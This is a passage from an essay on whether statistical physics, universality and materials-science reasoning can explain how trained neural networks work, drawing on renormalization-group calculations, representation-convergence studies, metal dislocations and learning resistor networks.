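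These mechanisms, however, would explain only scaling. If the skills account proved correct, we would know that networks acquire skills in order of usefulness and that this is why larger networks have lower losses, but we would still not know how a network performs any one of its skills.

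## Universality and explanation by leaving details out

According to the third premise, a law has a weakness if many different mechanisms obey it. Physicists often see this as a strength. Water near its critical point follows the same laws as a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, although water consists of drifting molecules and the magnet of atoms fixed in a crystal. Physicists call this universality, and they consider it explained once they can show why the differences between the water and the magnet don't matter. A defender of the physics of learning can therefore reply that finding one law behind many mechanisms may itself be an explanation.

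### Zooming out from a magnet

The renormalization group is a procedure for working out which details stop mattering as one looks at a system from further away. Take a magnet whose atoms sit on a triangular grid, each with a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to agree, and K is the strength of this tendency divided by the temperature. The probability of an arrangement gains a factor e^K for each neighbouring pair that agrees and e^(−K) for each pair that doesn't, so a hot magnet has a small K. The procedure goes as follows:

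1. Coarse-grain the grid by replacing each triangular block of three spins with one spin that follows the majority.
2. Work out the coupling K′ between neighbouring block spins.
3. Shrink the picture until the new grid looks like the old one, and start again with K′ in place of K.

The second step needs a short calculation. If a block's majority is up, either all three spins are up, with weight e^(3K), or one of them is down, which can happen in three ways with weight e^(−K) each. The average value of a single spin in the block is then

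m = (e^(3K) + e^(−K)) / (e^(3K) + 3e^(−K))

Two bonds join each pair of neighbouring blocks, and each bond contributes to the coupling between the blocks only to the extent that the spins at its ends align with the majority in their blocks. To a first approximation, the coupling between blocks is K′ = 2Km², where K is the coupling between neighbouring spins and m is the average alignment of a spin with its block's majority.

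At K = 0.336 this gives K′ = K, so the magnet looks the same at every scale. This is a fixed point of the procedure, and it marks the phase transition. A slightly hotter magnet with K = 0.30 goes to 0.28, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.17, and ends in complete disorder. A slightly colder one with K = 0.37 goes to 0.39, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.69, and ends with all its spins aligned. (The exact critical value for this grid is 0.275, so the approximation is crude, but the behaviour is right.)

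Near the fixed point, each step multiplies the gap between K and its critical value by about 1.62. Physicists call a detail relevant if its effect grows like this and irrelevant if its effect shrinks. For example, a weak extra coupling between spins two sites apart shifts the critical temperature a little, but its other effects shrink. If those effects halved at each step, ten steps would reduce them about a thousandfold while the gap in K grew more than a hundredfold.

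The factor 1.62 also gives an exponent. Each step makes the distance over which spins tend to agree √3 times shorter, measured in grid spacings. If that distance grows as the gap to the power −ν near the transition, then 1.62^ν = √3. This calculation uses no information about the chemistry of the atoms and gives a ν of about 1.1, compared with the exact value of 1.

We can describe water in the same way as the magnet if we divide its container into small cells and count an occupied cell as +1 and an empty one as −1. Molecules attract each other, so occupied cells tend to be next to each other, as aligned spins do. Rizi (2026) explains in *What is emergence, after all?* that the difference between the fluid's density and its critical density then corresponds to the magnetisation. Above 374 °C, liquid water and steam are no longer distinct. Just below that temperature, the difference between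 their densities grows as the 0.33 power of the distance from it, and so does the magnetisation of a magnet whose spins can only point up or down. Halving the distance lowers both by about a fifth.

Only a few features of a system still matter after zooming out. Rizi lists its symmetries and conserved quantities, its number of dimensions, and whether its interactions are local. Systems that share these features form a universality class. Iron's atoms can in fact point in any direction, so iron has a different symmetry and a slightly larger exponent.

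Physicists accept much of the third premise. Rizi writes that even extremely precise large-scale measurements usually can't single out one microscopic theory without extra assumptions. Universality of this kind holds only near a continuous phase transition. The blog post *Universality* (2021) suggests that people have overrated it by confusing it with emergence in general, since the details matter away from critical points. It describes a team in Oslo that looked for power-law avalanches in piles of sand and didn't find them. Only a particular type of uncooked rice produced them.

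### Minimal models

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) develop this reasoning into a general account of explanation. A minimal model omits nearly everything about the real system. They argue that it explains because someone has shown that the omitted details make no difference, not because it resembles the system. Ross's objection to the mechanists rests on the same idea.

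Their main example is a simulated fluid whose particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. No real fluid works like this, but when averaged over many particles, the flow through a pipe is fastest in the middle and falls off towards the walls as a parabola, as in a real liquid. An argument in the style of the renormalization group shows that fluids with local interactions, the right conserved quantities and enough symmetry all flow alike on a large scale. The argument therefore shows why the simulation can be used to model water, and why only these features matter to the large-scale flow.

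In *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015), the philosopher Marc Lange objects that this account has a flagpole problem. If the model explains the water because both belong to the same class, the water should explain the model equally well, and nobody thinks it does. Lange also argues that belonging to a class is itself a common feature, so the account is of the kind that Batterman and Rice reject. He denies that an explanation by symmetry is incomplete just because it doesn't explain where the symmetry comes from.

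McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain, which is a pattern found in many different fluids, not the flow of any one. Their demonstration explains the pattern, and the model is one more system that shows it, so there is no question of whether the model explains the fluids or the fluids explain the model. Without the demonstration, the match between the model's hopping particles and water could be a coincidence, and nobody could use the model to explain anything about water.

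This is a good answer to the flagpole problem. But Lange seems to have a point about common features, because all the fluids in the class share locality, conservation and symmetry. The demonstration adds a proof that sharing them is enough. For neural networks, it matters little whether the features or the proof provide the explanation, since a physicist would need both.

McKenna's reply relies on Batterman's distinction between asking why a particular strut buckled and why struts in general buckle at a certain load. Minimal models answer the general question. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, a later defence of the approach, likewise presents them as a way to explain patterns across systems with very different causes and mechanisms. So even on its defenders' account, this kind of explanation doesn't reveal the mechanism of any one system, which limits how far McKenna's reply can help the physicists.

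### A renormalization group for neural networks

To explain a regularity in neural networks this way, physicists would have to show which details of the networks are irrelevant to it. Zooming out has an obvious meaning in a magnet, but not in a network. *Deep learning and the renormalization group* (Bény, 2013) compares the blocks of spins to the layers of an image network, which combine small patterns such as edges into larger ones. But the energy of a typical magnet involves only small groups of neighbouring atoms, and these local interactions determine its behaviour on larger scales. Bény points out that photographs probably don't come from local laws of this kind. For example, rules about adjacent pixels don't determine where a rabbit's tail is in relation to its ears.

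Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, use a different notion of scale, based on how hard things are to learn. They start from an infinitely wide network in the lazy regime, in which features hardly change, and train it with random noise of strength κ on P examples. The function it has to learn splits into modes, which are patterns over the inputs, numbered from easiest to hardest. Averaged over data sets, the network learns this fraction of mode k:

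λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

Here λₖ measures how readily the network produces that mode. They assume that λₖ falls as a power law, k^(−1−α), as it does for many real data sets. With λₖ = 1/k², κ = 1 and 10,000 examples, the network learns 99 per cent of mode 10, half of mode 100 and 1 per cent of mode 1,000. With a hundred times as much data, it would learn half of mode 1,000.

Removing the hardest modes and rescaling the rest corresponds to grouping spins into blocks. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add a weak interaction between modes, which can represent the effect of finite width or a different loss function. They then calculate whether the interaction grows or shrinks as they repeat the procedure. In the models they study, the interaction becomes irrelevant when there is a lot of data, so networks that differ only in this interaction approach the same learning curve. The theory also gives the leading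 correction to that curve.

The theory connects scaling laws to fixed points and offers a new way to think about reusing settings tuned on a smaller problem. A system with few examples and another with many can lie on the same path through the procedure, in which case their statistics should be comparable. Not everything carries over from magnets, because the modes are discrete and all interact with each other. A single scaling exponent for each term therefore no longer makes sense, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues replace it with a "scaling interval".

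This does demonstrate irrelevance, but only under strong assumptions. The network must be very wide and stay close to the lazy regime, the data must follow a power law, and the training noise must reach equilibrium. The fixed point also becomes unstable if too much of the target function lies in the hard modes. Because the fixed point describes a network that doesn't learn features, the case for universality is strongest for networks in which there is the least for a mechanist to find.

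### Similar representations in different networks

Researchers have also found similarities between networks that do learn features. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different designs, starting weights and training data often form similar internal representations, sometimes down to individual neurons. Image generators of different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision and language models get larger, they become more alike in which items they place close together and which far apart. The researchers suggest that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

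Whether this is true depends on how one measures similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison with 1,024 pictures and their captions, giving the pictures to 17 vision models and the captions to 12 language models. One measure they used, centred kernel alignment, compares all the similarities between items at once. Another, mutual nearest neighbours, takes the ten items closest to a given picture in the vision model and the ten closest to its caption in the language model, and counts how many items are in both sets.

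They identified two ways in which larger networks can get higher scores by accident. First, with a fixed number of items, centred kernel alignment rises with the width of the layers, even if the two sets of activities are unrelated. For nearest neighbours, the score expected by chance is 10 in 1,023, or about 1 per cent, whatever the width. Second, researchers usually report the score of the best-matching pair of layers. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 such pairs, and the best of 900 scores will be high partly by luck.

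To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the best score each time. They counted only the part of the true score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. With centred kernel alignment, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the distances between items did not become more alike. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

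*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong distinction. The global measures used numerical similarities, while the local ones used only lists of neighbours, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of scale. The paper introduces a global measure that compares links between items rather than distances. For each model, all 1,024 items are joined into the tree with the shortest total length, which has 1,023 links, and the measure counts how many links two models' trees share. By this measure, all 204 pairs of models were more alike than expected by chance, and the similarity generally grew with model size.

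They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. When a 10 per cent mismatch cut a link's contribution to about 0.39, only 35 per cent of the similarity between trees remained. When the requirement was ten times as strict, 5.5 per cent remained. The figures for nearest neighbours were almost the same, at 39 and 5.8 per cent. So the models seem to be much more similar in which items are related than in how far apart those items are.

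The claim that this agreement is global is less secure. The shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are as local as possible. This may partly explain why the two measures correlate so closely (0.968) across pairs of models.

Similar neighbourhoods don't show that two networks represent the same things, either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If part of a network responds to both turtles and wet rocks, measures based on correlation can't settle whether it represents turtles or turtles-or-wet-rocks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers don't yet agree on what the shared "Platonic" object would be.

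No one has yet shown in general why representations should converge, but *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) does so for a simple case by solving a model in which a deep linear network sits inside a larger one. Most of the settings with the lowest possible loss do not give matching representations, so the task alone doesn't force the networks to be alike. Simon and colleagues attribute the match to the way training with random batches favours some solutions over others. This is the sort of explanation that Batterman and Rice describe, since it shows why differences between the networks don't matter, and the training process is an essential part of it.

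### Emergence as coarse-graining

Emergence is distinct from universality, though physicists who say that a network's abilities "emerge" often have universality in mind. Rizi ties emergence to coarse-graining. A property is emergent if a description that uses it can leave out most of the detail and still predict what happens next. Temperature is one such property. In contrast, the fraction of people immune to a disease can be too coarse a description to predict whether an outbreak will die out. If one person with measles infects 15 others, and everyone mixes evenly, an outbreak dies out once more than 14 in 15 people are immune. In a real population, the outcome also depends on who is immune and whom they meet.

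Researchers who study language models have often used the word "emergence" more loosely. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite a test of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Many papers call a jump like this emergence, but some such jumps become gradual under a more continuous measure of success. For instance, if the chance of getting each of three digits right rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of getting all three right rises from about 13 to 73 per cent.

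Krakauer and colleagues, complexity scientists from the Santa Fe Institute and Johns Hopkins, think that a jump in scores is neither necessary nor sufficient. They ask whether the network has reorganised itself so that a new, shorter description of it is possible. They look for several signs of this, not all of which have to be present:

- a new organisation that appears as the system grows
- a rapid change like a phase transition
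- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- the ability to apply what it learned on one task to another

They also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" systems such as gases and crystals, complex behaviour comes from many simple parts that follow simple rules. In "knowledge-in" systems such as brains, economies and language models, it comes from a complex environment, which adjusts each part individually. Nobody programmed a quartz crystal to produce a voltage when squeezed, so this property is clearly emergent. But a language model's training text already contains worked sums. If training copied in everything the model needs, its ability to add would be no more emergent than a calculator's. Researchers therefore can't establish emergence in a knowledge-in system from its behaviour alone, and have to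 look inside it.

Krakauer and colleagues judged in 2025 that the evidence on language models was suggestive but incomplete. The best case they discuss is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which is a far shorter description than its weights. Krakauer and colleagues object that this representation may be a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and that the evidence that the network uses it to choose moves was weak. The second objection seems too strong, because Kenneth Li and co-workers, who trained the network, altered the internal board and found that the predicted moves changed to match.

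They are more easily satisfied by an experiment in which the spectrum of an image network's weights changed from exponential to a power law just as the network's performance began to improve. They seem to relax their own standard here, since a working network and a broken one can have the same spectrum.

Krakauer and colleagues use the vocabulary of physics, but their standard for neural networks is close to the mechanists'. They want coarse variables that exist inside the network, that the network uses, and that predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights. Finding such variables for addition, and the rules by which they change, would show how the network adds. Emergence in this sense means that there is a mechanism at a level above the weights, so it doesn't compete with mechanism.

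### What a universality class leaves out

A universal quantity has the same value for every member of a class, so it can't explain any difference between them. We can't infer from the exponent of 0.33 whether we have water or a magnet, or that water's critical temperature is 374 °C. The critical temperature depends on the details that the renormalization group discards. Physicists rarely mind, because they can measure the temperature and they wanted to explain the exponent.

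For a trained network, the task is one of the details left out. In the theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, two exponents determine the shape of the learning curve. One describes how readily the network produces each mode, and the other describes how much of each mode the task requires. A network that recognises handwriting and one that recognises tunes could have the same two exponents, and their curves would then fall in the same way. The theory would explain this similarity, but it wouldn't identify which network reads handwriting or explain how it does so.

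A detail that is irrelevant to one behaviour of a network can matter to another. Swapping the labels of two classes of photograph in the training data, so that rabbits are labelled "turtle" and turtles "rabbit", does not change the typical loss but reverses the network's answers for those classes. A detail that physicists show to be irrelevant to the loss may therefore still be what someone else wanted to know about. The defenders' reply to the third premise succeeds for questions about what networks have in common, such as why their learning curves look alike, but it does not answer the question of how a particular network does its task.

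### Whether networks share algorithms

The defender could add that networks trained on the same task might also share the method by which they perform it. Simon and colleagues raise this only as a possibility. If the same mechanisms appeared in all large models, they would depend mainly on what those models have in common, and a theory of them could be simpler than a description of any one model. Simon and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar solutions to similar problems.

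If this is right, the third premise is much weaker, because training might always produce the same mechanism for a given task. An explanation of why training produces that mechanism would then cover every network in the class, including the one we asked about.

The evidence for similar representations gives this idea limited support, because a representation is only part of an algorithm. A network that identifies handwritten digits and one that only classifies them as odd or even could have identical hidden layers but combine the features differently in their final weights. Two networks could also compute the same hidden layer in different steps. The comparisons between vision and language models are even weaker evidence of a shared algorithm, since they use only the best-matching pair of layers. The matching pictures from different image generators are better evidence that the networks compute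 the same function, but they don't show that the networks use the same steps.

Even if we proved that different networks learn the same algorithm, we would not know what the algorithm is. If every network trained on addition carried digits as a schoolchild does, universality would let us apply what we learned from one network to all the others. But someone would still have to discover that the networks carry digits, either by examining the inside of one or by deriving it from the task and the way networks train.

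## Why physical theory explains simple materials

According to the fourth premise, averages explain materials because materials are simple in a way that trained networks are not. Gases and perfect crystals are simple, but most solids that engineers use are less so. Physicists can explain those solids too, though it took them longer and they needed more than averages.

### What makes a material simple

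A gas is disordered and a perfect crystal is completely regular, but averages work well for both, for the same reasons:

- The parts are alike. Any nitrogen molecule can take the place of any other, and so can any atom in a crystal of pure copper.
- The arrangement is either random or a repeated pattern. To describe a crystal, we need only the positions of the atoms in one small cell and the instruction to repeat it.
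- The forces are local. Each atom interacts mainly with its neighbours, so two cubic centimetres of copper hold twice the energy of one.
- The scales are far apart. Atoms sit a fraction of a nanometre from each other, engineers measure millimetres, and a perfect crystal has no structure in between.
- The question is about bulk behaviour, such as pressure or stiffness.

The last condition is about what the person asking wants to know, not about the material. A gas is too complicated for anyone who wants to predict where one particular molecule will be in a minute.

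When all five conditions hold, a calculation for one tiny piece applies to the whole material. To calculate stiffness, for example, suppose the atoms form a cubic grid with spacing a, and each bond acts like a spring of stiffness k. Stretching every bond by a small distance δ takes a force of kδ per bond. Each bond occupies a cross-sectional area of a², so the stress (force per area) is kδ/a², while the strain (the fractional stretch) is δ/a. Dividing stress by strain gives the elastic modulus, k/a, which doesn't depend on the size of the crystal. With k = 20 newtons per metre and a = 0.25 nanometres, the modulus is 80 gigapascals (GPa), which is about right for a metal.

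### The same ingredients in a different arrangement

A material is not simple if it has structure at scales between the atom and the whole object. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward give the example of a material made of thin layers that alternately conduct heat well and badly, but which looks uniform to the naked eye.

Let the two materials fill equal volumes and have diffusivities of 100 and 1, where the diffusivity measures how fast heat spreads. We can assume that both store heat equally well. If heat flows along the layers, it passes through all of them side by side, and most of it takes the easy route. The effective diffusivity is then the ordinary average:

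½ × 100 + ½ × 1 = 50.5

If heat flows across the layers, all of it has to get through every insulating layer. The resistances add up, and the effective diffusivity is the harmonic average:

1 / (½ ÷ 100 + ½ ÷ 1) ≈ 1.98

The same block therefore has a diffusivity about 25 times as high in one direction as in the other. Both values are averages, but to choose the right one we have to know how the ingredients are arranged, as well as what they are and in what proportions.

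Most real composites are less orderly than this, so materials scientists often start from a representative volume element, a sample much smaller than the object but large enough to contain a typical mixture. For concrete with pebbles a centimetre across, it might be a cube ten centimetres wide. If researchers can work out how heat flows through the sample, they can treat the whole object as many copies of it.

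Correlation functions can describe the arrangement inside the sample. The simplest gives the probability that both ends of a rod of a given length and direction, dropped at random into the material, land in the conductor. Suppose the conductor fills every other layer of the material, and each layer is one micrometre thick. Rods that point along the layers have both ends in the conductor half the time, whatever their length. Rods that point straight across the layers never do if they are one micrometre long, but do half the time if they are two micrometres long. In a thoroughly random mixture, long rods have both ends in the conductor a quarter of the time in every direction. The function therefore distinguishes the two arrangements even though the proportions are the same.

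Triangles and more complicated shapes capture more of the arrangement. Batterman and Woodward explain that the full set of such functions would determine the effective diffusivity, but that those beyond the two-ended rod are extremely hard to calculate, and very few methods in practice go beyond triangles. (They also suggest that image networks find statistics of this kind in photographs.)

Correlation functions are aggregate statistics that describe how parts are arranged, so the sceptic's second premise is wrong if it means that aggregates can't do this. They work for a simple material because it is statistically the same everywhere. A mechanical watch has no representative volume element, meaning a small sample that can stand for the whole, because we learn nothing about its gears by examining a cubic millimetre of its mainspring.

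### Why metals bend so easily

Materials scientists call a property structure-insensitive if it depends mainly on what a material is made of, and structure-sensitive if it also depends on how the material's defects or components are arranged. Measurements from the French engineering school IMT Mines Albi show both kinds in aluminium. The shear modulus, which measures how strongly a solid resists a small sideways push like one that makes a pack of cards lean over, is structure-insensitive. The elastic limit, which is the shear stress at which the solid stops springing back, is structure-sensitive.

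| Form of aluminium | Shear modulus (GPa) | Elastic limit (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Single crystal | 25 | 0.4 |
| Pure, many small crystals | 25 | 28 |
| Work-hardened | 25 | 99 |
| Duralumin (an alloy) | 25 | 360 |

Duralumin contains some copper, but the other three rows differ only in structure, and their elastic limits still differ by a factor of about 250. The modulus stays the same because it is an average over all the bonds, and a few misplaced atoms hardly change that average.

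In 1926 the physicist Yakov Frenkel estimated what the elastic limit of a perfect crystal should be. DoITPoMS's *Slip via dislocation motion*, a Cambridge teaching page, gives the reasoning. Take two neighbouring planes of atoms a distance h apart, with a spacing b between atoms in each plane, and slide the upper plane sideways by a distance u. The stress needed to hold it there is zero at the start, zero again when the atoms are halfway to their next resting places, and zero when they arrive. The simplest curve that does this is

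τ = τ_max · sin(2πu/b)

For small u, this is close to τ_max · 2πu/b. But for small u the crystal is also elastic, so the stress must equal the shear modulus G times the strain u/h. Setting the two equal gives

τ_max = Gb/(2πh)

If the spacing b between atoms along the slip direction equals the spacing h between slip planes, a perfect crystal should yield at a shear stress of G/2π, or about a sixth of its shear modulus G. For the densest packing of atoms, the estimate is about a fifth of G.

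For aluminium, the estimate G/2π is about 4,000 MPa, but the single crystal in the table yields at 0.4 MPa, about 10,000 times lower. The estimate is also far too high for other metals. A lecture slide from FAMU-FSU College of Engineering lists predictions of 3 to 30 GPa for metals and measurements of 0.5 to 10 MPa for single crystals, so even the lowest prediction is 300 times the highest measurement.

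The calculation assumes that a whole plane of atoms slides at once. In 1934 Egon Orowan, Michael Polanyi and Geoffrey Taylor proposed that slip instead spreads from a defect, now called a dislocation. The simplest kind is the edge of an extra half-plane of atoms that stops partway through the crystal. The atoms along this edge are already out of place, so a small push can make them change neighbours, which moves the edge over by one atom. Once the edge has crossed the crystal, the upper part has slipped by one atomic spacing, although only one line of bonds had to break at a time. Princeton University's *Plastic Deformation* compares this to moving a carpet by kicking a ruck from one side to the other.

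DoITPoMS also gives a simple formula for the stress needed to move a dislocation, 3G·exp(−2πw/b), where w is the width of the distorted region. The stress is about G/180 if that region is one atomic spacing wide, and about G/96,000 if it is two. For aluminium, the second value is 0.26 MPa. This is close to the measured 0.4 MPa, but the calculated stress depends so strongly on the width that the agreement may be luck. The formula does show that a dislocation could easily account for a factor of 10,000.

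Nobody had seen a dislocation in 1934. According to Kiel University's *Heroes of Dislocation Science*, the three inventors reasoned their way to the idea from the structure of crystals and their surprisingly low strength. Parts of the original papers were questionable or incomplete, and Frenkel was among those who opposed the idea. Peter Hirsch recalled that many metallurgists had thought dislocations "figments of the imagination of solid state physicists". His group recorded dislocations with an electron microscope in the mid-1950s, and its films of them moving convinced many of the doubters.

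The dislocation meets Machamer and colleagues' full definition of a mechanism. It is a part of the crystal that moves in a definite way, and its movement produces the bend. It also passes Woodward's test. Fine particles in Duralumin obstruct dislocations, making the alloy stronger than pure aluminium. Tin whiskers, hair-like crystals with almost no movable dislocations, can come close to the ideal strength. The average over a perfect crystal left out this mechanism because a perfect crystal has no dislocations.

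Averages became useful again once physicists knew the mechanism. Hammering a metal creates more dislocations, which get in each other's way. If a cubic metre of the metal contains dislocation lines with a total length of ρ metres, the typical distance between them is 1/√ρ, and forcing one past its neighbours takes a stress of roughly Gb√ρ. For aluminium with 10¹⁴ metres of dislocation line per cubic metre, which is plausible for a hammered metal, this gives about 70 MPa, compared with an elastic limit of 99 MPa for the work-hardened aluminium in the table. The density of dislocations is an aggregate statistic, like the density of a gas, but nobody had a reason to measure it before knowing what dislocations do.

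### Cracks and disappearing crystals

Fracture is even further from the behaviour of a gas. In the early 1920s the engineer A. A. Griffith worked out when a crack in a brittle solid will spread. A growing crack releases elastic energy but uses up energy to create new surface. For a crack of length 2a, the release wins when the stress exceeds

σ = √(2Eγ/πa)

Here E is the material's resistance to stretching and γ is the energy needed to create a square metre of surface. For glass, with E = 70 GPa and γ = 1 joule per square metre, a crack two micrometres long spreads at a stress of about 210 MPa, and one a hundred times as long spreads at 21 MPa.

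Two glass rods can have the same average crack length and very different strengths, because a rod's strength depends on its worst crack. The pressure of a gas gets steadier with more molecules, but a longer glass fibre is more likely to contain a bad crack. If each metre has a 1 per cent chance of one, a hundred-metre fibre will survive only 37 per cent of the time. These statistics are useful to someone who buys a thousand fibres, but to find out whether a particular fibre will hold, we have to look for its cracks.

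A commenter on *Quick paper review* points out that behaving like a gas is a very generic property, whereas fatigue and fracture strength can depend sensitively on the particular sample. The commenter thinks the great triumph of statistical physics was discovering that some properties depend on details and others don't, and expects the properties of neural networks to lie along a spectrum between the two.

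Some Liberty ships of the Second World War were lost when their hulls cracked. According to Kiel University, Orowan played a central part in the reappraisal of these losses, which found that poor welds were sensitive to notches and that the cold of the North Atlantic made this worse. The case shows that explaining a fracture involves combining a general theory of how cracks spread with facts about where the weak points are. The average strength of the steel would not have explained the losses.

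A material's history can matter too. Many molecules can pack into more than one kind of crystal, called polymorphs, and the first to form isn't always the most stable. It may last for years, until a tiny seed of a more stable form appears and makes later batches crystallise in the new way. This happened to the HIV drug ritonavir in 1998, when a less soluble crystal form appeared in the factory. The manufacturer had to withdraw the capsules because it could no longer reliably make the original form. Thermodynamics, the theory of bulk averages, can predict which form is more stable, but not when the first seed will appear, which is a matter of chance. After that, the form a new batch takes may depend on whether the room contains dust from an old one.

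Materials science explains all of these cases, so the fourth premise is wrong if it means that physical theory explains materials only when they are simple. Averages alone are enough to explain the stiffness of a perfect crystal, but we also need to know the arrangement of the parts to explain that of a composite. Explaining the strength of a metal requires a mechanism that shows which average matters, and explaining why a ship broke requires both the mechanism and the particular flaw. Learning machines therefore differ from materials in degree, and the difference depends on the question. Asking why a kind of network usually trains well is something like asking why aluminium is stiff, while asking why one network labelled a rabbit a turtle is more like asking why one ship broke in two.

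### Materials that learn

Physicists have also trained some materials, so they can study learning in them directly. *Loss of material trainability through an unusual transition* (2022) describes simulated networks of springs that learn to pass a movement from one place to another. Training repeatedly strains the network at the input and output sites along the desired motion, while the springs slowly change their natural lengths to relieve the stress. The desired motion gradually becomes the easiest one for the network to make. *Training precise stress patterns* (2022) uses a similar rule to control the stress in many springs at once.

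Electrical versions are easier to analyse. Adjustable resistors connect a set of nodes. When someone applies voltages at the input nodes, the other voltages settle almost at once to the values that waste the least power. A training rule then slowly changes the resistors until the output voltages are right. Both the wasted power and the error therefore fall during training. *The Physical Effects of Learning* (2023), by Stern, Liu and Balasubramanian, finds that this kind of training aligns a network's physical responses with its task. This suggests that someone could discover what a network has learned by disturbing it and measuring its response.

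Stern, Guzman and colleagues (2024), in *Physical networks become what they learn*, worked out how. Their method relies on "soft" patterns of voltage, which take little power to produce. For example, a network might have two groups of well-connected nodes with only a few poor conductors between them. Raising all the voltages in one group together takes little power, because current can flow only through the poor conductors. In this soft pattern, the voltage drops almost entirely across those conductors.

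Stern and colleagues trained a simulated network to reproduce the voltage difference between two input nodes at two output nodes. It split into a high-voltage region and a low-voltage region with a "crack" of low conductance between them, and its softest pattern showed the same two regions. When one soft pattern dominates, they showed that the effect of a resistor on the error is proportional to

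(v₁ − v₂)²

where v₁ and v₂ are the voltages at its two ends in that pattern. An experimenter can estimate the pattern from the network's responses to random disturbances, and so find the resistors that matter most without knowing the task. The method assumes weak inputs, to which the network responds in proportion. Stern and colleagues left the harder case of several important soft patterns to later work.

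In *Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks*, Guzman, Martins and colleagues (2024) studied simulated networks of 300 nodes trained to perform tasks. They calculated a "susceptibility" for each resistor by adding up the squared voltage drops across it when a unit of current enters at each node in turn. In one task, the network had to produce two outputs, each a specified weighted sum of two inputs. The resistors with high susceptibility tended to be the ones that would damage the result most if changed. The same was true of a network that sorted points into three classes with 99 per cent accuracy.

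Researchers could also see how the networks did their tasks. Susceptible resistors conducted worse than their neighbours and blocked the current. Some formed walls that maintained a voltage difference, and others formed corridors that steered current to an output. In the two-output task, the second output node was about equally far from both inputs but had to depend half as strongly on the second input as on the first. In the trained network, a wall separated that output from the second input but not from the first.

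This explanation by parts, activities and organisation came from physical measurements. It is also relevant to the third premise. Guzman and colleagues trained the network for the same task from four different sets of starting conductances and got four quite different layouts. In most cases, the important resistors couldn't be identified from their conductances alone, but in all four layouts the most susceptible resistors conducted less than their neighbours. So the solutions differed in detail but shared a feature that helped explain each of them.

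Guzman and colleagues overstate their case when they write that such insight "does not exist for artificial neural networks" because these have no physical landscape. An artificial network doesn't settle into a state of least power, so their shortcut is unavailable. But researchers can record and alter every weight, and they found the attention heads that pick out "Mary" in GPT-2 Small without a physical landscape. The resistor networks are also easier to explain than they look because they are linear and, like deep linear networks, have little hidden algorithm to find. A nonlinear network can settle into several states, each with its own susceptibilities, and how these relate is an open question.

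### How much the outside of a network reveals

These physical measurements required a response at every resistor, unlike bulk measurements such as pressure or temperature. In *Blind directions of physical learning networks*, Nguyen and Vu (2026) ask how much an experimenter can learn from only a few accessible nodes.

The simplest case is a hidden node between two accessible ones, with a resistor on each side. An experimenter can measure only the total resistance from outside, so resistors of 1 and 3 ohms look the same as two resistors of 2 ohms. If the hidden node instead connects through one resistor each to three accessible nodes that have no other connections between them, the experimenter can make three independent measurements and work out all three unknown resistances.

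Nguyen and Vu then studied a grid of 16 nodes and 32 resistors, with eight accessible nodes. Eight nodes form 28 pairs, so the measurements can fix at most 28 numbers. There must therefore be at least four independent ways to make small changes to the resistors without affecting the measurements. For one choice of accessible nodes, there were seven. By changing the resistors step by step in one of these ways, Nguyen and Vu made one resistor's conductance 15.2 times as large while adjusting the others, and the response at the accessible nodes stayed the same to about 16 decimal places. This proves the third premise for these networks, because a whole family of different interiors gives the same steady measurements at those eight nodes.

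More electrodes don't always help. Suppose four hidden nodes connect to each other and to every accessible node, but the accessible nodes don't connect directly to each other. Once there are eight accessible nodes, adding another accessible node outside the hidden group reveals nothing more about what was hidden. Placing an electrode on one of the hidden nodes, however, removes three blind directions.

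The choice of which quantity to measure also matters. Nguyen and Vu compared electrical networks with spring networks that had the same connections. A voltage is a single number, whereas a node's movement also has a direction. In 90 test networks, the movements revealed as much as the number of measurements allowed, while the voltages fell short of that limit by an average of 6.87 directions. Anyone who claims that outside measurements can't reveal a mechanism therefore has to specify which measurements they mean. The input-output behaviour of a trained material usually doesn't determine its internal structure, but measurements at the right places inside can reveal how it works.

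### Lazy and rich training as elastic and plastic deformation

In a footnote, Simon and colleagues compare lazy and rich training to the two ways a material can deform. Under a small force, a material deforms elastically. Its shape changes in proportion to the force, and its atomic structure stays the same. Under a larger force, it deforms plastically. The response is no longer proportional, and the structure changes. Lazy training, which barely changes a network's features, would be the elastic case, and rich training the plastic one.

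The comparison between lazy training and gently bending a material works well for the size of the change. Lazy training moves the weights only slightly and a gentle bend moves the atoms only slightly, so a linear theory is accurate in both cases.

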